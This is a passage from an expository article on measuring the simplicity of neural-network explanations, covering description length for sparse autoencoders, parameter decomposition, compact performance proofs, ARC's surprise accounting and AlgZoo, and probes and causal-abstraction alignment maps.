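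To see when splitting features shortens the description, suppose that features A and B are each present in 10% of inputs. A dictionary can list A and B, or "A only", "B only" and "both". The two dictionaries reconstruct the inputs equally well. Encoding a binary feature that is on with probability *p* takes an average of −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits per input.

| How often A and B occur together | Average active features, unsplit and split | Bits per input, unsplit and split |
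|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (unrelated) | 0.20 and 0.19 | 0.938 and 0.954 |
| 8% of inputs (usually together) | 0.20 and 0.12 | 0.938 and 0.685 |

Splitting always reduces the number of active features, as it does in both rows, because one feature replaces two whenever A and B occur together. However, it reduces description length only in the second row, where the combination is common enough to justify a separate feature.

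A related case is a feature that can occur only with another, as "bird" can occur only with "animal". A code that mentions birds only after it has mentioned an animal is always shorter than one with separate features for birds and other animals, even though the separate features are sparser. The saving can be tiny, however. If 10% of inputs contain an animal and half of those contain a bird, the code is less than 1% shorter.

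Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that switching to description length solves three problems: unwanted splitting, the choice of dictionary size and the lack of a unique set of features. The evidence is weaker than this claim suggests, since it consists of one experiment on images of digits and a few idealised examples. The dictionary size also depends on the error limit, so the researcher has to choose that limit instead. A commenter on the blog version asked whether one autoencoder might give a shorter description at a loose limit and another at a strict one. An author expected so, at least when all strengths have the same precision, but had not tested it rigorously.

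### What larger dictionaries contain

Later work has made a single correct dictionary look less likely. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes by moving features from one to another. Some features in the larger dictionaries captured information the smaller ones missed, while others resembled features the smaller ones already had. The paper concludes that training larger autoencoders is unlikely to produce one set of units suited to every task, and that the choice of size is subjective.

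Interpretability scores are not enough to decide the choice either. In the usual test, a language model writes a one-sentence description of a feature and then uses it to predict which new texts will activate the feature. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from the research group EleutherAI, reports that there is little agreement on which benchmarks to use, and that such tests do not separate the clarity of the feature from the quality of the description.

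Description length has been more useful for comparing different kinds of dictionary. Some concepts take several numbers to describe. A colour, for instance, has a position on a circle of hues, and a sparse autoencoder needs many separate features to cover that circle. A block-sparse featurizer groups features into small blocks and switches each block on or off as a whole. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) explains that an entire colour circle can therefore count as one item. At the same number of active features, the ordinary autoencoder usually reconstructs better because it can combine features freely, but recording which features are active takes more bits. Choosing any 40 features out of 4,000 takes about 319 bits, while choosing 10 blocks out of 1,000, with four features in each block, takes about 78.

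*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applied this measure to the activations of a vision model and found that blocks of features gave shorter descriptions at the same level of error. The best block size was two to four features, and it shrank as the dictionary grew. Description length works well for this comparison because the two methods use their flexibility in different ways, and counting active features would not capture that difference.

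### Idle features and leftover error

A short description of a network's activations may still be a poor explanation of its behaviour. Later layers do not use some of the information in the activations, but an autoencoder trained to reconstruct them still needs features to represent it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, citing work by Braun and colleagues, call the strengths of such features "effectively free parameters". The network would give nearly the same output whatever values they had, so a researcher could include any number of these features in an account of why the network gave a particular answer, and no test of the answer would show that they did not belong.

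Features that have no effect on the output also add to the description length. If 20 of the 65 active features in the GPT-2 example were idle in this way, they would take up about 430 of the 1,405 bits. The MDL-SAE procedure offers a partial remedy. The researcher can base the error limit on how much worse the network predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activations. Dropping an idle feature then saves bits without increasing the error.

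The opposite problem is that MDL-SAE doesn't count the bits needed to correct the error the features leave, because it treats all error within the limit as acceptable. In the GPT-2 example, this error is 7% of the variance. The MDL principle requires counting the bits needed to correct it, and there could be many. If the error has no pattern, halving its typical size takes one bit for each of the 768 activations, which would make the description more than 50% longer.

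Researchers can record activations exactly, so the remainder isn't measurement noise, which is often right to ignore. The network also goes on to use the activations, so a remainder that is a small share of the variance can still matter a great deal to behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that OpenAI trained on GPT-4. When its reconstruction replaced the activations of a single layer, GPT-4 predicted text no better than it had after 10% of its pretraining.

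### From activations to weights

Bushnaq and colleagues look for a short description of the weights each input uses, rather than of the resulting activations. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), splits each weight matrix of their four-layer language model into a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents. Each subcomponent responds to one pattern in its input and adds one pattern to its output. A matrix may have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A leftover matrix holds whatever the subcomponents miss, so the total always equals the original weights.

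A second network estimates the "causal importance" of each subcomponent for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. A value of 0 means that weakening or removing the subcomponent should not change the model's output for that token. Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms.

| Loss term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output after random weakening of unimportant subcomponents |
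| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output after the most damaging weakening that an optimiser can find |
| Importance minimality | Many important subcomponents per token |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important for many tokens |
| Leftover size | Large values in the leftover matrix |

The adversarial term is there to rule out lookup tables. Without the two reconstruction terms in this form, the method could create one subcomponent for each training example that produces the right output, and treat all the others as unimportant for that example. The fit would be perfect, but the subcomponents would have nothing to do with how the model works. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that one could construct them without looking inside the model. But if unimportant subcomponents may be switched back on in any combination, thousands of these subcomponents will interfere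 with each other and ruin the output.

The frequency term reflects the number of bits needed to describe a subcomponent precisely enough. Rounding a subcomponent's numbers causes a small error each time the model uses it, so subcomponents that are used more often need more precise descriptions. If the resulting error grows with the square of the rounding error, as it usually does near a best fit, each doubling in use requires another half bit per number. The BIC penalty grows at the same rate with the number of observations.

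The frequency penalty also favours splitting a subcomponent that does unrelated jobs. Suppose a subcomponent does two such jobs, each on a different 250 of 1,000 tokens. Splitting it in two leaves the importance penalty unchanged at 500 uses, but the frequency penalty, which multiplies uses by the logarithm of uses, falls from about 4,480 to 3,990.

The decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents and used about 10,000. An average token needed 205 of them, or 2.1%. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times 38,912, the number in use hardly changed. They compared this with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate a layer's calculation. The number of transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. This difference is good evidence that testing combinations of removals prevents feature splitting, at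 least in a small model.

The description is short, but the errors are substantial. The table shows how well the model predicts text when the subcomponents replace its weights. The last column gives the point in pretraining at which the original model predicted equally well.

| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the leftover matrix | 2.72 | 82% |
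| Unimportant subcomponents randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important subcomponents only | 2.94 to 3.02 | 8–12% |

The last row corresponds to the short explanation. Its extra loss is only 0.3 to 0.4 bits per token, but most of pretraining goes into gains of that size. VPD compares well with the GPT-4 autoencoder, since VPD replaces nearly the whole model rather than just one layer. The comparison is rough, though, because the two models are so different.

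The decomposition is also fragile under a long search for damaging removals. After 20 steps, the output diverged from the original by 0.83 on a standard measure, and after 320 steps by 40, which is much worse than guessing tokens at random. Bushnaq and colleagues had hoped for more robustness than this, though they do not want complete robustness, because a strong enough search can exploit harmless noise in unused parts of the model.

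As a practical test, the researchers edited one subcomponent by hand to change which emoticons the model writes. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers had picked this task because the model seemed to handle it with a few dedicated subcomponents, so the test favoured editing by hand.

The network that estimates causal importance adds complexity that the description length leaves out. Based on its published dimensions, it has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Someone who only wants a record of which subcomponents mattered for a past input doesn't need this network. But an explanation is supposed to predict new cases, and predicting which subcomponents a new input will need requires either the network or experiments on the model.

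Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the computation, but they minimise the length of a description of the weights it uses, which they call "merely a proxy measure". A short description of the weights doesn't guarantee a short description of the computation. In one theoretical model, eight separate circuits add up to a matrix as simple, by the usual measure, as any one of them. They added the frequency term in response to cases like this, and they expect that there are others. They also have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. Their diagrams show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given input, but don't contain enough information to calculate the model's output.

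### The cost of interpreting the parts

None of these methods measures the full explanation a person would need. A list of 65 feature numbers or 205 subcomponent numbers means nothing without a description of what each feature or subcomponent does, and neither method counts the length of those descriptions. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge this omission in a footnote.

Gauderis and colleagues include it in what they call compositional description length. They represent a model as a diagram of boxes, which transform information, and wires, which carry it. The total has two parts:

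compositional description length = representation cost + interpretation cost

The representation cost is the number of bits needed to describe the wiring and the contents of every box. It depends only on the model and the chosen code, so a computer can minimise it. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to describe how to translate those contents into terms a person understands, and it varies from person to person.

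Their theorem shows that the shortest statement of the finished explanation is never longer than this total. The proof has two steps. First, the model and the translation method are enough to produce the explanation, so the explanation needs no more bits than those two together. Second, the boxes and the wiring are enough to rebuild the model, so the model needs no more bits than they do.

Researchers cannot calculate the length of the shortest explanation, but the theorem gives them an upper limit that they can calculate. This limit may be far above the true length. If a researcher reduces it from 2,000 bits to 1,700, the shortest explanation might have been 500 bits all along, and the theorem would hold for both totals.

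Gauderis and colleagues illustrate the representation cost with a small classifier that takes 64 inputs and identifies an animal and its colour. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire.

| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Weights | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large box | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour parts share a component | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Animal and colour parts separate | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

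The separate version is both the shortest and the easiest to understand. They regard the exact number of bits assigned to each part as less important than the direction of the change. The last step saves bits whatever those numbers are, because it removes a wire and eight weights. But if each box or wire took more than about 75 bits, the single box would be the shortest description, even though it explains nothing about how the classifier works.

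A shorter diagram can have parts that are harder to understand. Gauderis and colleagues show that simplifying a diagram lengthens the total description unless it saves at least as many bits of representation as it adds in interpretation. Separating the animal and colour parts saves 80 bits, so the total would grow by 20 bits if the new parts took 100 more bits to explain. They clearly do not in this example, but nobody knows how to measure the bits needed for interpretation in a real network.

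Their solution is to choose a code that gives short descriptions to the kinds of structure people tend to find understandable, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If the code ranks models in the same order as the interpretation cost does, every simplification shortens the total. This guarantee depends on that assumption, and checking it would require the measurements of human understanding that the code was meant to replace.

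## Counting surprise in bits, and proofs as a test of explanations

Someone who understands why a network gets the right answers should be able to prove, without trying every input, that it gets them. Researchers can therefore score an explanation by turning it into a proof that the network is accurate. A good explanation gives a short proof that guarantees high accuracy.

Trying all 1,024 strings would prove that the network that counts ones is always right. The rotating-signal explanation allows a shorter proof with ten checks, one per detector. If each detector's error is less than 9 degrees, the ten errors add up to less than 90 degrees, which is too little to change any answer. The stored-table explanation doesn't shorten the proof, because a table can only be checked entry by entry.

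### Proofs about networks that find the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each network reads a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of lists.

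The explanation has two steps. First, a transformer's attention mechanism gives each number in the list a share of influence over the output, and in these networks a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as one smaller by 1. Second, the network copies whatever it attends to, which is nearly always the largest number.

To use this explanation, Gross and colleagues wrote programs that read a network's weights and output a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Each program comes with an argument that, for any network, its output never exceeds the true accuracy. The proof consists of that argument and a record of the program's run, and its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

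| What the proof does | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% |
| Tries all 16.8 million lists | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Tries only lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treats all numbers well below the largest as one worst case | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The third proof uses the facts that the order of the numbers hardly matters and that attention takes a weighted average. It is about four million times shorter than trying every list and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. The last proof also uses the way attention grows with the size of a number. It is another 16 times shorter, but the guarantee falls by another 25 points.

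The program uses the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. A proof therefore has to allow for the most harmful value of an unknown constant, whereas the marginal likelihood averages over the possible values. Proposing an unobserved mechanism does not strengthen a proof either. If a researcher claims that a backup detector exists and it does not, the program will not find it in the weights and the guarantee will not rise.

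Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on every network. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer numbers unexplained. Fully describing a network's behaviour takes about a billion numbers if the network is treated as a black box, about 16,000 under the assumptions of the third proof, and about 8,000 under those of the last. Proofs of the same length guaranteed more for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

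But the guarantee depends on the proof writer's skill as well as on the explanation. Without one algebraic trick for adding up two sources of variation, the last proof guarantees 35% instead of 70%, though it takes about the same number of operations. In another pair of proofs, a cruder bound on the leftover error from one component reduces the guarantee from 63% to 0.0003%.

Proof length measures simplicity by the time needed to check an explanation, rather than by its number of parts or the length of its description. A very short description therefore scores badly if checking it takes a long calculation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see the proof method as a way to evaluate explanations of a network's mechanism, however they were produced, because it rewards accuracy and simplicity directly.

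### Why guarantees weaken in larger networks

Suppose the network that counts ones had to handle 100 digits instead of ten, and each detector was off by 3 degrees, half of them in one direction and half in the other. The errors would mostly cancel, and the network would answer almost every string correctly. A proof based only on the size of the errors has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, so it can guarantee an answer only for strings with fewer than 30 ones, about one string in 60,000. A longer proof could account for which errors cancel, but that would require much of the work the explanation was supposed to save.

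Gross and colleagues had the same problem with their transformers. They replaced several matrices in the attention calculation with simple approximations, each with a small error. The worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was worthless. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation for why noise doesn't build up from layer to layer. If so, even a correct explanation of a large network may yield no useful guarantee.

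### The dispute over networks trained on group operations

Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) gave contradictory explanations of one kind of network, which gave researchers a chance to use proofs to judge between them. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that can be done one after another, such as the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network receives two of these reorderings and has to name the single reordering that has the same effect as doing both.

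Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network represents each reordering as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and finds the reordering whose matrix matches the product. Stander and colleagues proposed that it sorts reorderings into sets. A typical set contains every reordering that moves, say, the second object to the fourth place. Each neuron detects whether the answer lies outside a particular set, and the network combines these results.

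In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 such networks and found structure that neither account had described. The most common form involves five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Every reordering of the five objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges these points. The network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points, and the neurons' combined output is highest for the correct answer.

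They turned this explanation into a guarantee in four steps.

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which its correct answer beats the best wrong one. The symmetry of the explanation makes this margin the same for all 14,400 pairs of reorderings, so one run is enough.
3. Calculate how far the real network's outputs could be from the idealised ones.
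4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than that distance. The real network must be right on all of them.

A similar procedure applied to the set-based explanation of Stander and colleagues guaranteed 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues also got no useful guarantee from the matrix explanation, because it didn't explain how the neurons multiply matrices. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every pair (0.75 seconds instead of 2.20).

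The earlier explanations were right about individual neurons but mistakenly treated the features they described as a full mechanism. All 100 networks had both the features described by Chughtai and colleagues and those described by Stander and colleagues. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights fit the new description if and only if they fit both of the old ones. But many different choices of weights fit the set-based explanation, for instance, and some of them would make the network perform badly, so a proof based on that explanation has to assume one of the bad choices.

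The new explanation is more detailed than its rivals, so a simple count of its claims would have ranked it last. The extra detail was worth including because it removed freedom that the other explanations left. The new explanation also accounts for why networks learn one type of four-by-four matrix much more often than another of the same size, a puzzle that Chughtai and colleagues had reported. The first type needs a set of only five points, and so at least 25 neurons, while the second needs ten points and at least 100 neurons. The difference in how often networks learn the two types was already known, but Wu and colleagues did not have to adjust any constant to fit it.

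The dispute is settled for only about half of the networks. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that 45 networks departed from the explanation, for example by leaving out some pairs of points. The guarantee averaged almost zero for these 45 networks and 91.7% for the other 55. This result is useful in itself, because both earlier sets of observations hold for the 45 networks and would not have shown that anything was missing.

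A guarantee of 0% counts against an explanation less strongly than a high guarantee supports it. Wu and colleagues accept that their proof for the set-based explanation may have given a needlessly low guarantee, since there is no rule for translating an informal explanation into a program. Still, the more usual test, intervening on a network's activations, did worse. Stander and colleagues had used it and got results that fitted their account, but when Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which that account could not be true, the results pointed in the same direction.

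### Assuming no structure until somebody finds it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, does not expect proofs to work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, released alongside their paper, explains that a proof has to rule out every harmful interaction between parts of the network, including accidental ones. Proving that something has no hidden structure is notoriously hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although everyone expects it.

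ARC proposes to treat networks as mathematicians treat π. In a heuristic explanation, one assumes that quantities are unrelated unless somebody has pointed out a connection, then makes a best estimate. The estimate can change when somebody finds more structure. ARC produced a heuristic explanation for the networks that find the largest of four numbers, roughly following the reasoning of the third proof but approximating the errors instead of assuming the worst. The resulting estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees were.

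An estimate that allows assumptions needs some protection against convenient ones. ARC's answer is surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The first term counts coincidences inside the explanation, which are facts it needs but gives no reason to expect. ARC also describes this term as the number of free parameters in the explanation. A fact with two equally likely alternatives adds one bit, and a constant that has to be right to one part in 1,024 adds ten. The second term is the number of bits of surprise left in the behaviour once we have the explanation.

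The two terms correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its guarantee. There is no rule for choosing between a short proof that guarantees 70% and a long one that guarantees 95%, but the two terms are both in bits, so a researcher can add them. ARC notes that the total resembles the Bayesian information criterion (BIC).

For the network that counts ones, the rotating-signal explanation has a complexity penalty of 43 bits, the same penalty as in the marginal likelihood for its ten angles. It removes all 1,024 bits of surprise in the answers.

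### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's main example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses a single input. The inputs feed two halves of the circuit, each a tree of seven AND and OR gates with NOT gates scattered along the wires. A final OR gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

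| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits left in the behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates also follow a pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output could equally well have been TRUE or FALSE, so 256 TRUEs are 256 bits of surprise.

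The first explanation is that the final gate is an OR. It could have been an AND, so this fact takes 1 bit to specify. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the surprise of 256 TRUEs falls to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.

The next explanation compares the two halves wire by wire. There are 15 pairs of matching wires, including the two wires that lead into the final gate. In the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate. In the other seven, either both wires have one or neither does. Each pair could have been of either kind, so the pattern takes 15 bits to specify.

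This pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree. The first pairs of wires always carry opposite values, a correlation of −1. Each pair then enters a matching pair of gates. If one gate is an AND and the other an OR, their outputs are also opposite. If the gates are the same type, the opposition disappears on average. Before anyone looks at the gates, the two cases are equally likely, so the correlation halves at each of the three layers and reaches −0.125 at the final gate. The final OR outputs FALSE only when both halves are FALSE, which is now slightly less likely, so its chance of outputting TRUE rises from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125, or 0.78125. The 256 TRUEs now carry 91.17 bits of surprise.

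The researcher has now used 15 bits of explanation to remove 15.08 bits of surprise. This is a net gain of only 0.08 bits, but the pattern of NOT gates also makes the last explanation possible. Wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate in the same place. There are seven such pairs, and describing them takes 7 bits. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, this means that one half always outputs the opposite of the other. An OR gate with opposite inputs always outputs TRUE, so these 7 bits remove all of the remaining 91.17 bits of surprise.

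The order of discovery therefore matters, and the total is a good way to compare finished explanations but a poor way to decide which unfinished ones to drop. A researcher who noticed the pairing of AND and OR gates first would have needed 7 more bits to describe it and saved none elsewhere, because with unknown NOT gates on the wires the two halves are still unrelated on average. The total would have risen to 114.25 bits. Anyone who accepted only additions that immediately lowered the total would have rejected half of the correct explanation.

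To judge whether an explanation with fewer than 23 bits exists, ARC compares the total with the amount of selection that went into the behaviour. The circuit's designer chose the top half at random, copied and negated it to make the bottom half, and joined the two with an OR. The 23 bits account for every choice fixed by that construction, so nobody should expect to find further structure. By the same reasoning, a stored table is a good explanation of a network that has simply memorised its answers, because no other explanation will have a lower total.

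### Which circuits could it have been?

Counting the final OR gate as 1 bit assumes that it could only have been an AND or an OR, with equal probability. Readers objected that this is arbitrary. The number of bits depends on a reference class, the set of circuits that the researcher regards as possible, together with their probabilities. If only one wire in ten normally had a NOT gate, the pattern of NOT gates would count as about 22 bits instead of 15. A researcher who had already seen the circuit could even choose a class in which one half always negates the other, so that the whole pattern would count as 0 bits.

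Jacob Hilton, the ARC researcher who wrote the account, agreed that the choice was "somewhat arbitrary" and called it one obstacle to making the method precise. He wants to allow explanations that use several reference classes, or even subjective ones that match no exact probabilities. That would make the method apply more widely, but also give researchers more freedom to lower the number of bits counted against an explanation. Hilton said that a paper in preparation explored the problem without resolving it.

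The objection matters more when the advantage is small. An advantage of 0.08 bits could disappear with a slight change of reference class, but the 84-bit difference between the last two explanations would remain under most reasonable choices. For a trained network, the random weights it had before training also provide a reference class that nobody chose to suit a particular explanation.

Another reader asked how surprise accounting differs from minimum description length. Hilton replied that the two share a basic idea but have different purposes. Minimum description length is used to choose a model for some data. If the data are 256 TRUEs, it would choose a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. Surprise accounting takes the actual circuit as given and is used to explain its behaviour.

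The methods also count bits differently for patterns. A suitable description language could express "the first eight pairs of wires all differ" in a few bits. Surprise accounting counts 8 bits however short the sentence is, because that is how unlikely the pattern was. A researcher therefore cannot lower an explanation's bit count by wording it more concisely, although choosing a convenient reference class has much the same effect.

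### AlgZoo

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, applies these ideas to trained networks. It is a collection of small models, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, that perform simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC counts a model as fully understood if the total surprise of its explanation is at most the number of bits of selection that training applied to the model.

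| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Fully understood, at about 40 bits |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not understood |

The smallest model scores each of the two positions and picks the one with the higher score. In each of six wedge-shaped regions of possible inputs, the difference between the scores is a simple formula with one coefficient for each number. In four of the regions, the model is right because a particular coefficient is the larger one. The other two regions contain the boundary where the two numbers are equal, so the coefficients there have to match almost exactly, and they do, to within about one part in 2,048.

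The explanation uses 14 bits to specify the signs and rough sizes of the parameters, 4 bits to identify the larger coefficient in each of the four regions, and 22 bits for the two near-matches. ARC used the size of the mismatch to estimate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate, so almost no surprise remains. ARC did not measure how many bits of selection training had applied, but judged the total of 40 plausible because training probably had to make those coefficients match.

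This explanation requires checking the regions one at a time, which would not work for a deeper model because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks for the model with 32 parameters. In the model with 432 parameters, it identified what 5 of the 16 neurons do, including one that tracks the largest number before the latest one. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, and ARC could not turn the partial account into an estimate of the model's accuracy.

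ARC did build a network by hand that performs the same task with 99% accuracy, using 22 neurons based on what those five neurons do. ARC does not count this as an explanation of the trained model because it could not match most of the trained neurons to the ones it designed.

Two readers responded to the challenge in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found a formula, based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far, that accounts for 99.2% of the variation in four neurons. The formula has two coefficients for each neuron, and these change with the number of steps since the largest number appeared, so there could be as many as 80 fitted constants. The constants vary in regular patterns, so a shorter formula may exist, but until somebody finds it, surprise accounting would count each constant separately.

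The other reader, Keane, described the model's internal state as moving along a spiral, with its position recording where in the list a number occurred. When asked to estimate the model's accuracy from its weights, Keane produced a set of simplified calculations, one for each of the 90 possible placements of the largest and second-largest numbers. These show clear differences depending on which of the two comes first. But neither reader gave an estimate, so both explanations were still incomplete by ARC's standard.

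### From bits of surprise to a race against sampling

By the time ARC released AlgZoo, it was using surprise accounting mainly to define full understanding. Its more practical test for everyday work was whether an explanation could estimate a network's average behaviour at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs, for the same amount of computing.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* uses the name "matching sampling principle" for the conjecture that this is always possible. With enough computing time for 10,000 runs, their average has a squared error of about one ten-thousandth of the variance of the outputs. An estimate based on the network's structure has to do as well in the same time. It also has to be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, this means the method may not rely on the assumption that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. If a network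 outputs 1 on 100 inputs for no known reason, a mechanistic method cannot be used to draw conclusions about the other inputs without an explanation.

Understanding helps most with rare events. Suppose a disaster requires three independent faults, each with a chance of one in a million. It would take about 10¹⁸ random runs to observe the disaster. Someone who knew that the faults were independent could estimate the probability of each one separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

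Unlike surprise accounting, this test gives no credit for a shorter explanation. The explanation may be as long as the network itself, and no person has to be able to read it. Without a further condition, a researcher could write the right answer into the explanation as a single constant fitted to the quantity in question. ARC prevents this by requiring good estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the network. In AlgZoo, it suggests adding noise to the weights and checking the method on the altered models, where a constant fitted to the original would be wrong. Both conditions limit flexibility by testing an explanation on new cases, without counting its parameters or bits.

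The best results so far are for untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied simple layered networks with random weights. Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of activations layer by layer, using averages, correlations and higher-order statistics. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range in the amount of computation used, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. These results show that the method can work without worst-case assumptions, but they do not test an explanation of anything a network has learned.

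Someone has to find a trained network's structure and supply it to the method. In a 2026 overview of the research, a member of ARC guesses that the best way to express structure is some form of compression, and admits that the team does not fully understand any non-trivial example. *Returning to ARC*, by the organisation's executive director, gives a less than 50% chance that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than training a network to produce it.

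ARC is also running a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. Ranking methods by error and computing time does not penalise constants that a method's designer tuned to improve the score. ARC therefore awards some of the prizes at its own discretion, and its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say the judges are less interested in methods that rely heavily on "fine-tuned constants".

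## Probes and maps flexible enough to fit any network

To check a claim such as "this layer stores whether the number of ones is odd", a researcher needs a tool that connects the claim to the numbers inside the network. Researchers usually fit that tool to data, so an explanation with no fitted parameters of its own can still depend on thousands of them for its success. Parameter counts, description lengths and bits of surprise can all leave the tool out. A flexible enough tool will seem to confirm the claim for almost any network.

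### Probes that compute the answer themselves

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen property from a network's activations. Suppose the first layer of the network that counts ones copies the ten digits, and a researcher trains a probe on that layer to predict whether the number of ones is odd. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold, can be right on at most 62% of the 1,024 strings. A probe with ten hidden units can be right on all of them, because ten units are enough to count the ones, so its perfect score shows only that the layer still contains the digits.

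*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) recounts how researchers argued over this problem. A probe's design reflects an assumption about how networks store information. Researchers had no accepted theory of how networks do this, so they could not say how complex a probe should be.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed testing probes with control tasks. The researcher gives every word a random label, trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels, and subtracts its accuracy from the original probe's accuracy on the real property. The network never learned the random labels, so accuracy on them measures how much the probe can memorise. Suppose a large probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy and random labels with 90%, while a small one manages 95% and 60%. The difference is 7 points for the large probe and 35 for the small one,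 so the small probe gives better evidence that the activations contain parts of speech.

Elena Voita and Ivan Titov applied minimum description length to probes in 2020. They counted the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender and receiver retrain the probe after each batch of labels and use it to encode the next batch, so the total includes the probe's early mistakes. If a layer stores the odd-or-even answer directly, the probe might learn to read it after a dozen labels, which take about a dozen bits to send. If the layer stores only the digits, the probe might need several hundred labels, at about one bit each, before it beats guessing. Both probes could end up perfectly accurate, but their description lengths would differ by hundreds of bits.

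In the same year, Tiago Pimentel and colleagues suggested training probes of many sizes and plotting their accuracy against their complexity. Accuracy rises early if the property is easy to read, but only once the probe is large if the probe has to compute the property. With this method, researchers don't have to choose how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies, but they still have to decide how to measure complexity, and the curves for two layers may cross.

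According to Sutter and colleagues, the debate was never resolved. Even if a very simple probe can read a property, later layers may ignore it, and no complexity penalty removes this limitation of probes. Many researchers therefore moved from reading activations to changing them.

### Alignment maps and interchange interventions

The theory of causal abstraction compares a network with an algorithm that has named intermediate variables. The algorithm is a valid description of the network if changing one of its variables affects the answer in the same way as changing the corresponding part of the network.

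For the network that counts ones, a candidate algorithm might check whether each half of the string contains an odd number of ones, then answer "odd" if exactly one half does. A researcher can test whether some layer stores the result for the left half.

1. Choose a base string, 11000 00000, whose left half is even, and a source string, 10000 00000, whose left half is odd.
2. Run the algorithm on the base string, but replace its result for the left half with the result from the source string. The algorithm now answers "odd".
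3. Run the network on both strings and record the layer's activations.
4. Use an alignment map to convert each set of activations into the same number of new coordinates. The researcher has assigned some of these coordinates to the left half.
5. Copy those coordinates from the source run into the base run, convert the result back into activations, and let the network finish.
6. Check whether the network also answers "odd".

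This procedure is an interchange intervention. The share of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The map is necessary because networks seldom give each variable its own neurons. Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which fits the map to make the explanation succeed. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the map until the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. The original version allows only rotations and similar rigid transformations, but even these have many fitted parameters. A rotation of 16 activations has 120 adjustable angles, and a rotation of 1,024 activations has more than 500,000.

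### A map from any network to any algorithm

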